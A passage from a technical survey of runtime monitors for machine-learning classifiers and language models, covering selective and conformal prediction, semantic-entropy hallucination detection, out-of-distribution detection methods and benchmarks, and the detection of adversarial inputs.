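Selective prediction lets a model answer when its uncertainty is low and abstain otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. In the hypothetical test of 1,000 images above, the monitor accepted 830 predictions, of which 810 were correct. Coverage was 83%, and accuracy on the answered images was 97.6%, compared with 90% for the classifier alone.

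Lowering coverage usually raises accuracy, so evaluators plot accuracy against coverage and measure the area under the curve. In ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, every method except Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.91, and only a few beat plain softmax confidence.

Their results also show that comparing monitors by AUROC alone can be misleading. Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, were considerably better than the others at detecting their own errors. But the networks trained this way were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy after abstention, which also depends on how accurate the network is without a monitor.

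### Conformal prediction

Selective prediction does not by itself promise any particular error rate. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, but for a set of classes instead of a single answer. In the most common version, developers set aside $n$ labelled examples that they did not use for training and choose a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$. They then proceed as follows:

1. For each example, compute one minus the softmax value of the correct class.
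2. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the cut-off $q$.
3. For a new input, output every class whose softmax value is at least $1 - q$.

Suppose nine examples have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The position is 8, so $q$ is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 0.40. Softmax values of 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03 give the set {pedestrian}, while 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 give {pedestrian, cyclist}. A monitor can accept sets with exactly one class and reject the rest.

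The set $C(X)$ for a new input $X$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier will produce large sets. The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new input would not change their joint probability. If they are exchangeable, the new input's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it falls within the first eight of ten places at least 80% of the time.

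This guarantee is an average over inputs and calibration sets, so a system with 80% coverage overall may have much lower coverage at night. The guarantee also does not apply to the subset of predictions that a monitor accepts. Suppose 50 of 100 prediction sets contain two classes and always include the right one, while the other 50 contain one class each, 30 of which are correct. Coverage is 80%, but a monitor that accepts only single-class sets is wrong on 40% of those it accepts.

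Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If fog pushes the softmax value of the correct class below 0.40 on half the images, coverage falls to 50%, and the method does not detect the drop. For a novel input, the set cannot contain the correct class. Successive video frames are also not exchangeable with a collection of unrelated photographs. Developers can recalibrate after detecting drift, but this requires new labels or assumptions about how the distribution changed.

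### Semantic entropy in language models

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so the entropy of its sentences can overstate its uncertainty about the answer. If it answers a question ten times with ten different sentences that all mean "Paris", the entropy of the sentences is 3.3 bits, even though the answer is the same each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before computing the entropy. They sample ten answers and use another language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, the two go into the same cluster. The semantic entropy is

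$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer in cluster $c$. A simpler variant uses the share of answers in each cluster. If seven of ten answers name one protein as a drug's target and three name another, the result is 0.88 bits.

Semantic entropy is designed to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The method can also make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case it separated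 "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so produced a false alarm on a correct answer.

All ten answers come from one model, so semantic entropy measures the spread of that model's output rather than disagreement between plausible models. A question with several valid answers can therefore score high even when nothing is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues warned that the method cannot help when a model is consistently wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small language model, gave the same wrong output ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) on one set of questions. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

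*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers produced only one cluster, and so had a semantic entropy of zero. With GPT-5.4, the standard method's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. A score based on the probabilities of individual tokens did better on all seven benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81, but it can also fail when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

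Part of the failure probably comes from the clustering. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, which is a cruder test than mutual implication. On financial summaries, the answers formed a single cluster in 99% of the hallucinated cases. A measure that kept the degrees of similarity between answers reached an AUROC of 0.75 on these summaries with GPT-5.4, against 0.49 for the standard method, so the answers evidently differed in ways the clusters concealed. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same measure scored only 0.47.

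*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that persistent errors are harder to detect and correct than errors that vary with the wording of the question. It calls the persistent errors confabulations, which is nearly the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' definition.

### Running cost

Softmax confidence adds almost no computation because the classifier already produces it. Ten passes with dropout take about ten times as long as one unless they run in parallel. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten take 200, but a camera delivering ten frames a second allows only 100 milliseconds per frame. An ensemble multiplies training computation and memory as well as inference computation. A shallow ensemble reduces all three by sharing most of the network and duplicating only the output layers.

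The extra computation does not always improve detection. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors for a drone that chooses an emergency landing spot from a camera image. Their basic monitor examined each candidate spot again at full resolution, which took 2.1 seconds per image. Adding ten dropout passes raised this to 34.5 seconds, but the monitor still caught 82% of the unsafe spots. The researchers suggest that this may be because the network had only two dropout layers.

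Computing semantic entropy requires generating about ten answers to each question and comparing them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which require less computation. These probes are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a language model's internal states.

### Certain and wrong

Taking more samples does not help detect a mistake that every sample shares. If all members of an ensemble are certain that a pedestrian is a cyclist, the total entropy, the average entropy and the disagreement are all zero. Ferreira and colleagues list overconfidence as one reason a network's raw output scores cannot be used directly to detect failures.

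A model that is too simple for its task can produce such errors. For squared error, Wizgall and colleagues define the true epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predictions that the data leave plausible, plus the squared difference between the mean of those predictions and the deployed model's prediction. Suppose the data make distances of 10 and 14 metres to a pedestrian equally plausible. The mean is 12 and the variance is 4. If the deployed model predicts 20 metres, the squared difference is 64 and the epistemic uncertainty is 68. But an ensemble of equally simple models may agree on 20 metres and give an estimate of zero. Every method Wizgall and colleagues tested tracked the variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty.

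*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that such bias also distorts the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If several models fit straight lines to data that follow a curve, they will agree closely and treat the remaining errors as noise. Their aleatoric estimate is then too high and their epistemic estimate too low, which wrongly suggests that a better model would not help.

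Errors in the training data have a similar effect. If the labels consistently mark scooter riders as pedestrians, every ensemble member trained on them will probably learn the same mistake. A backdoor is worse, because members trained on the same poisoned data may all confidently predict the attacker's chosen class.

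## Out-of-distribution detection

The models in an ensemble can all give the same answer for an input unlike anything in their training data, so a confident classification is weak evidence that the input resembles that data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to measure this resemblance directly. The most widely studied ones use values that a trained classifier already computes, namely its logits and the activations of its last hidden layer (called the input's features).

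Papers on these detectors usually report AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution test images. A lower FPR95 is better.

### Scores from the logits

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which modifies softmax confidence in two ways. It works as follows:

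1. Run the image $x$ through the network, divide the logits by a temperature $T$, apply softmax and take the largest value, $S(x;T)$.
2. Change every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this value: $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$.
3. Run $\tilde{x}$ through the network and reject the image if $S(\tilde{x};T)$ is below a threshold.

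The pixel change helps because it tends to raise the value more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The temperature is often very high, such as 1,000, and with three or more classes it can change how images rank. Confidence depends mainly on the gaps between the largest logit and the next-largest logits at $T = 1$, but almost entirely on the sum of the gaps between the largest logit and all the others at $T = 1{,}000$. For example, logits of (6, 3, −3) and (6, 2.3, 2.3) both give an ordinary confidence of about 0.95, but their gaps add up to 12 and 7.4, so the first image ranks as more familiar at a high temperature.

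With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the share of OOD images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% when the images were crops from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a different network trained on CIFAR-100, and whole images shrunk to size instead of crops, the share fell only from 79.2% to 55.9%. Liang and colleagues also chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they then tested on. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but a deployed monitor has no sample of the inputs it must catch. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) therefore chooses $\varepsilon$ without OOD data.

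The energy score is simpler. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, at a temperature of 1, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

where $z_i$ are the logits. A higher energy is more suspicious. Suppose two images have logits of (9, 4, 4) and (5, 0, 0). Softmax gives both a confidence of 0.987, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The log-sum-exp values are 9.01 and 5.01, so the energies are −9.01 and −5.01, and a threshold of −7 accepts the first image and rejects the second. Liu and colleagues show a real pair like this, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. Their confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, and their energies −11.19 and −7.11.

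Replacing softmax confidence with an energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUROC on photographs of textures fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Much of the gain was therefore specific to the 95% threshold.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, since training tends to lower the energy of the training data. But the standard training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so the logits (9, 4, 4) and (5, 0, 0) give the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't require familiar images to get larger logits, although in practice they often do.

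### Distances between features

Mahalanobis distance uses the features $h(x)$ instead. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around their class means. The suspicion score is the squared distance to the closest class:

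$$s(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the closest class mean is (2, 1). Inputs at (4, 1) and (2, 3) are both 2 units from the mean. The first scores $2^2/4 = 1$. The second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$ because the second feature rarely varies that much.

Lee and colleagues got their best results by adding a pixel change like ODIN's and combining scores from several layers. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the OOD images, the plain distance caught 54.5% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold, compared with 86.6% for ODIN and 96.4% for the full method. Much of the method's early reputation is therefore due to these additions, which a simple implementation leaves out.

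The formula suits classes whose features form similar bell-shaped clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and found that the features of real classes do not follow a normal distribution. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length 1, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and stores the vectors of all the training images. A new image's score is the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored vector:

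$$s(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. The scaling is essential because the raw distances performed poorly. The method needs a lot of memory, since 50,000 training images with 512 features each take 25.6 million stored numbers, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix.

The same experiments compared several scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes.

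| Score | House numbers | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 53.8 | 10.9 | 28.4 | 55.6 | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance have almost the same average, but Mahalanobis distance is much better on house numbers and much worse on Places365. Nearest-neighbour distance has the best average, although it is not the best on any of the five datasets.

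### Clipping and combining: ReAct and ViM

Unfamiliar images often drive a few units to very high activations, which can inflate the logits and make the image look familiar. ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li (2021) introduced in *ReAct*, caps each feature at a limit $c$ before the last layer:

$$\bar{h}_j(x) = \min\bigl(h_j(x),\, c\bigr)$$

The network then recomputes the logits from the capped features, and the monitor applies an ordinary score such as energy. Suppose a logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 has a logit of 3.0, and an unfamiliar one with features of 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0 has a logit of 7.3. The higher logit makes the unfamiliar image look more familiar. Capping each feature at 1 changes the logits to 2.9 and 2.3, so the familiar image now has the higher one.

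The usual cap is the 90th percentile of the activations on familiar data. On an ImageNet classifier, this lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. Capping at the 65th percentile raised it to 74.6%, because the cap removed too much useful information. The 90th-percentile cap lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.3 points, but the system can avoid this by using the original activations to classify the images it accepts. In the same tests, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance accepted 87.4% of the OOD images. Sun, Guo and Li attribute this to the difficulty of fitting 1,000 classes.

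Logits contain less information than features. A last layer that turns 512 features into ten logits must give many different feature vectors the same logits, and an unfamiliar image may differ from the training images only in ways this layer ignores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, recover some of this information by adding an invented class:

1. Shift the features so that the last layer needs no constant term, and find the main directions along which the training features lie.
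2. For a new image, measure the length $r(x)$ of the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply $r(x)$ by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that $\alpha r$ has the same average on the training images as the largest logit.
4. Treat the result as one more logit. Its softmax value is the suspicion score:

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

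With the pedestrian's logits of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5, an extra logit of 1.0 gives a score of 0.04, and an extra logit of 5.0 gives 0.70. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha r(x) + E(x)$, so it amounts to energy plus a penalty for unusual features. On one large ImageNet classifier, ViM's AUROC averaged 0.909 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier score.

### Training with outliers

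Developers who can retrain the model may give it examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a term to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{out}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x)\Bigr]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the $K$ known classes. The second penalises confident answers on the outliers and is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability. If an outlier gets softmax values of 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03, its penalty is 1.99 before multiplication by $\lambda$. With three equal values, the penalty would be 1.10.

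For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used varied photographs from the web as outliers, after removing copies of CIFAR images. They measured the false-alarm rate on familiar images at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, which is the reverse of the FPR95 above. This rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. A house-number classifier trained with the same photographs also became better at detecting emojis, so the benefit can extend beyond the kind of outlier used in training. Artificial noise did not work as a source of outliers because the classifier memorised what noise looks like.

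Liu and colleagues applied the idea to energy scores, training the network to keep energy low on familiar images and high on outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution ranks inputs in the same order as a binary classifier trained to separate the two datasets. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen outliers, and a shifted input that resembles neither dataset may be classed as familiar or as an outlier.

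Training with outliers can also make the model less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with outliers and one without. The one trained with outliers was more than ten percentage points less accurate on images with covariate shift. This trade-off could be harmful for a car in fog, because the training would improve the monitor's detection of unknown objects but make the model worse at recognising known ones.

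### Near and far benchmarks

To benchmark OOD detection, researchers take a classifier trained on one dataset, mix that dataset's test images with images from another, and measure how well a score separates the two sets. The second dataset normally has different classes, so most benchmarks test for novelty.

OpenOOD, the most widely used collection of such tests, divides them by difficulty. Near-OOD images are close to the known classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD images differ more (Genç et al., *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, 2026). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the near datasets, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and Places365 as the far ones. For the road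 classifier, a horse-drawn cart would be near-OOD and an X-ray image would be far-OOD.

Benchmarks label images as in- or out-of-distribution by the dataset they come from, so the labels can be wrong for individual images. Wang and colleagues found that the "bubbly" images in a texture collection overlap with ImageNet's "bubble" class. They therefore built a new test set of 17,632 individually checked images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have a similar problem. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from its truck class. If the classifier classifies a pickup as a truck and the monitor accepts the prediction, the benchmark counts this as a failure.

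Benchmarks for object detectors can give misleading results. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes a common procedure that counts every box the detector draws on an image from the OOD dataset as incorrect, whether or not the box contains an unknown object. The procedure ignores unknown objects that get no box.

Rankings on these benchmarks differ between near and far OOD. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods on three sets of known classes. Its proposed method ranked second on average for near OOD and third for far OOD, and Generalized ODIN ranked last for near OOD on every set. The type of image also matters. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) extends the comparison to newer benchmarks, including OpenMIBOOD, which consists of medical images. Because researchers developed and tuned most of the methods on everyday photographs, the paper searches for new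 settings on each benchmark, using validation images that include OOD examples. A developer without such examples could not repeat that search.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, lets a detector compare an image with written class names. MCM, a baseline in *In or Out?* (2023), measures the similarity between the image and each name and applies softmax to the results. More recent detectors add negative texts, names of things outside the known classes. If the known classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", a photograph of a deer may match the negative text "deer" much better than any of them, and the detector can then reject it.

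*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports the following results for a detector of this kind. NINCO is a set of images chosen to contain none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Known classes | OOD images | Distance | OOD images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 37.3% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 60.1% | 0.842 |
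| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | Near | 60.9% | 0.842 |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 18.2% | 0.967 |

Separating animals and vehicles from handwritten digits is a solved problem, but on the near datasets the detector accepts between a third and two thirds of the unknown images. In a comparison on ImageNet, *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that conventional detectors, which use a classifier trained on all 1.2 million images, were typically stronger than vision-language models on near OOD. The paper's own method, which trains on synthetic images near the boundary of the known classes, was the best on far OOD.

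These detectors also measure something different from energy or feature distance. CLIP has probably seen thousands of deer, so the deer is unfamiliar only because it is missing from the list of classes. The score comes from CLIP, so, like the results of the input checks, it does not depend on the model being monitored.

### When detection is learnable

Better scores might close the gap on near OOD, or there might be a limit that no score can overcome. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study this mathematically. They consider a collection of possible situations $D$, each a mixture of a familiar and an unfamiliar distribution, and a set $H$ of rules that a detector may use. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$, given only a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples, satisfies

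$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[R_D(A(S))\bigr] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \leq \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every situation in the collection. Here $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of rule $h$. With enough familiar data, in other words, the algorithm must come close to the best available rule without ever encountering an unfamiliar input.

Detection fails this test if the two distributions overlap and the available rules include one that accepts all familiar inputs and one that rejects all unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar images have brightness values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. An image at 0.7 could be either. The best rule accepts it if unfamiliar images are rare and rejects it if they are common, so any fixed choice is wrong in one of the two cases. More training images do not help, because they contain no information about how common unfamiliar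 images will be.

Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap. Suppose the training images have brightness values of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.52. An unfamiliar kind of image could occupy a narrow gap around 0.44, and no finite sample can rule this out for every possible pair of distributions. The theorem assumes that the set of rules has limited complexity, which normally makes ordinary classification learnable.

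The positive results need further restrictions. Fang and colleagues formalise far OOD as the case where a minimum distance $\tau$ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. Detection is then learnable under suitable conditions, and nearest-neighbour distance is one method that works. In near-OOD tasks, familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, so detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues leave that question open, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

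*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that these results are too pessimistic. Fang and colleagues require the same number of examples to be enough for every situation in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri let the number depend on the situation, so a familiar distribution with many scattered clusters may need more examples than a compact one. Under this weaker definition, far OOD detection is learnable in general. Detection with non-overlapping distributions is also learnable if all the familiar distributions, or all the unfamiliar ones, have sufficiently smooth densities. Non-overlap alone is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

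Their main algorithm accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it. For far OOD, this means accepting everything within $\tau$ of some training example. With training values of 0.41 and 0.47 and a $\tau$ of 0.05, it accepts everything from 0.36 to 0.52. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows $\tau$, but developers can't measure the distance to inputs they have not yet encountered.

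### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity

A network may give unfamiliar images features similar to those of its training images, even if their pixels are very different. Li and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because a classifier can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck. In their view, feature scores measure whether the features are unusual and logit scores measure whether the class is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. They argue that minor changes to the formulas can't fix this.

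One experiment used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as out-of-distribution inputs to a small classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for cats and dogs were much the same.

To find out how much of the error any feature score could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and OOD images, though detectors normally have no OOD examples to learn from. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the oracle's error was over 5% even with the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on an internet-scale collection of images. Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, and most of the difference came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved its AUROC by more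 than ten points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so developers would have to know what kind of OOD data to expect before choosing them.

Logit scores flag some in-distribution images and miss some out-of-distribution ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is reasonably uncertain which to name. Although these images are in-distribution, the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model was as certain about striped textures, which are out-of-distribution, as about familiar images, so detection was close to chance.

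Li and colleagues reject several popular remedies on similar grounds. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more familiar data, so a model with unlimited data would have almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Adding an "anything else" class works only for inputs that resemble the training examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more closely.

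### Replies to the objection

Li and colleagues call the error behind the 5% figure irreducible, but some of it may be avoidable. The oracle uses a flat boundary through the features of one layer, whereas nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores can produce curved ones. Lee and colleagues also found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last one did. Li and colleagues' evidence that developers cannot identify the useful features in advance would still stand if so.

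A score can also be useful when it doesn't measure exactly the right quantity, provided that it usually flags the same inputs as a score that does. Benchmarks show that this is often the case for far OOD inputs, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have favourable properties that worst-case theorems don't take into account. But the results for energy and Mahalanobis distance on house numbers and Places365 show that the agreement depends heavily on the pair of datasets. The argument therefore supports using a score to detect the kinds of input on which developers have tested it, but gives much less support to using it as a general alarm for anything unfamiliar.

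Broader training weakens the argument about cars and trucks, since a network that has learned thousands of categories is more likely to have features that distinguish a dog. Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, but found that the useful features accumulate very slowly as models grow. The near-OOD results for CLIP-based detectors are consistent with this.

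Finally, some of the failures they count may be harmless. One test used a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors using uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, at the usual threshold. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model gets it wrong. This reasoning does not apply to QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so the model's three answers do not fit. The detectors accepted more than 92% of those inputs too.

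## Detection of adversarial inputs and attacks

Unlike fog, an attacker can study a monitor and keep changing an input until it passes. Mohseni and colleagues point out that engineering guidelines therefore separate safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which somebody exploits a weakness on purpose. This difference affects how to interpret a detection rate, because an attacker may need only one success. If a monitor catches 98% of attacked images in a test and an attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

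The operator can also block the sender at the first alarm. The attacker then succeeds only if the first attempt passes, which has a 2% chance. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) similarly argue in *Feature Squeezing* that detecting an attacker's failed attempts on an online service can be valuable in itself. Blocking the sender doesn't help against an attacker who prepares the image elsewhere.

How well a detector works depends as much on what the attacker knows as on how persistent the attacker is. A static attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack is also designed to evade the detector. Most published detection rates were measured against static attacks.

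Researchers usually limit how much the attacker may change an image by requiring the distance between the original and changed images to be at most $\varepsilon$. If an attacker changes one pixel value by 3 levels and another by 4, the $L_\infty$ distance (the largest single change) is 4, the $L_2$ distance (Euclidean) is 5, and the $L_0$ distance (the number of changed values) is 2.

### A second classifier trained on attacks

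The most direct detector is a classifier that learns from examples of attacks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to one layer of a finished image classifier and train it as follows:

1. Attack every training image with a chosen method, which gives one altered copy per original.
2. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1.
3. Freeze the classifier's weights and train the small network to predict this label from the classifier's activations at that layer.

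The small network outputs an estimated probability that the input is adversarial. In experiments by Metzen and colleagues, a detector trained on one attack also recognised similar and weaker ones, but this leaves open how well it would detect stronger or unrelated attacks. They also considered an attacker with access to both networks. To harden the detector, they generated new attacks against its current version throughout its training.

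Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, instead retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. They tested it on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. On two of these datasets, the extra class caught more than 80% of the adversarial inputs. On the third it often missed them, but an attacker had to make changes 150% larger to mislead the model. The retrained model classified some of the undetected adversarial inputs correctly.

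### Statistical tests and density estimates

A detector might manage without examples of attacks if attacked inputs are statistically unusual. Grosse and colleagues argue that they must be, since the model would classify them correctly if they followed the training distribution. This argument assumes a model that makes no errors on familiar inputs, which is rarely true. Attacked inputs may still be unusual in practice, so Grosse and colleagues tested for a difference using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a group of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with a group of $m$ inputs $x'_j$:

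$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x'_j) \right)$$

The test searches a chosen class of functions for the $f$ whose average differs most between the two groups. If one of these functions measured fine-grained noise and averaged 0.5 on 50 recent images but 0.2 on 50 normal ones, the MMD would be at least 0.3. The test then repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

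Batches of 50 attacked inputs were often enough for a confident result. But the test can only show that a batch contains attacks, not which inputs were attacked. It also becomes less reliable as the number of attacked inputs falls, so it is unsuitable for a car that must react to a single altered road sign.

Density estimation scores each input individually. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve at the stored activations of every training image and adds up their heights at the new image's activations. A low total is suspicious. PixelDefend, described in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), instead uses a generative model's likelihood for the image's pixels. This method also calls for caution, given the problem with raw likelihoods on house numbers.

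*VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested kernel density estimation on several attacks. The method reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.43 to 0.55 on ImageNet, about the same as guessing. Extracting the activations of 1.2 million ImageNet images took about 36 hours, and storing them took 4.8 gigabytes.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A normal image and an attacked one can have equally many neighbours at the same average distance, in which case density cannot separate them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four. In ordinary space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The rate of growth therefore indicates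 how many dimensions the data occupy around a point. If $r_i$ is the distance from an input $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

Four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a dimensionality estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give an estimate of 8.5. The second estimate is higher because the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, as points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be.

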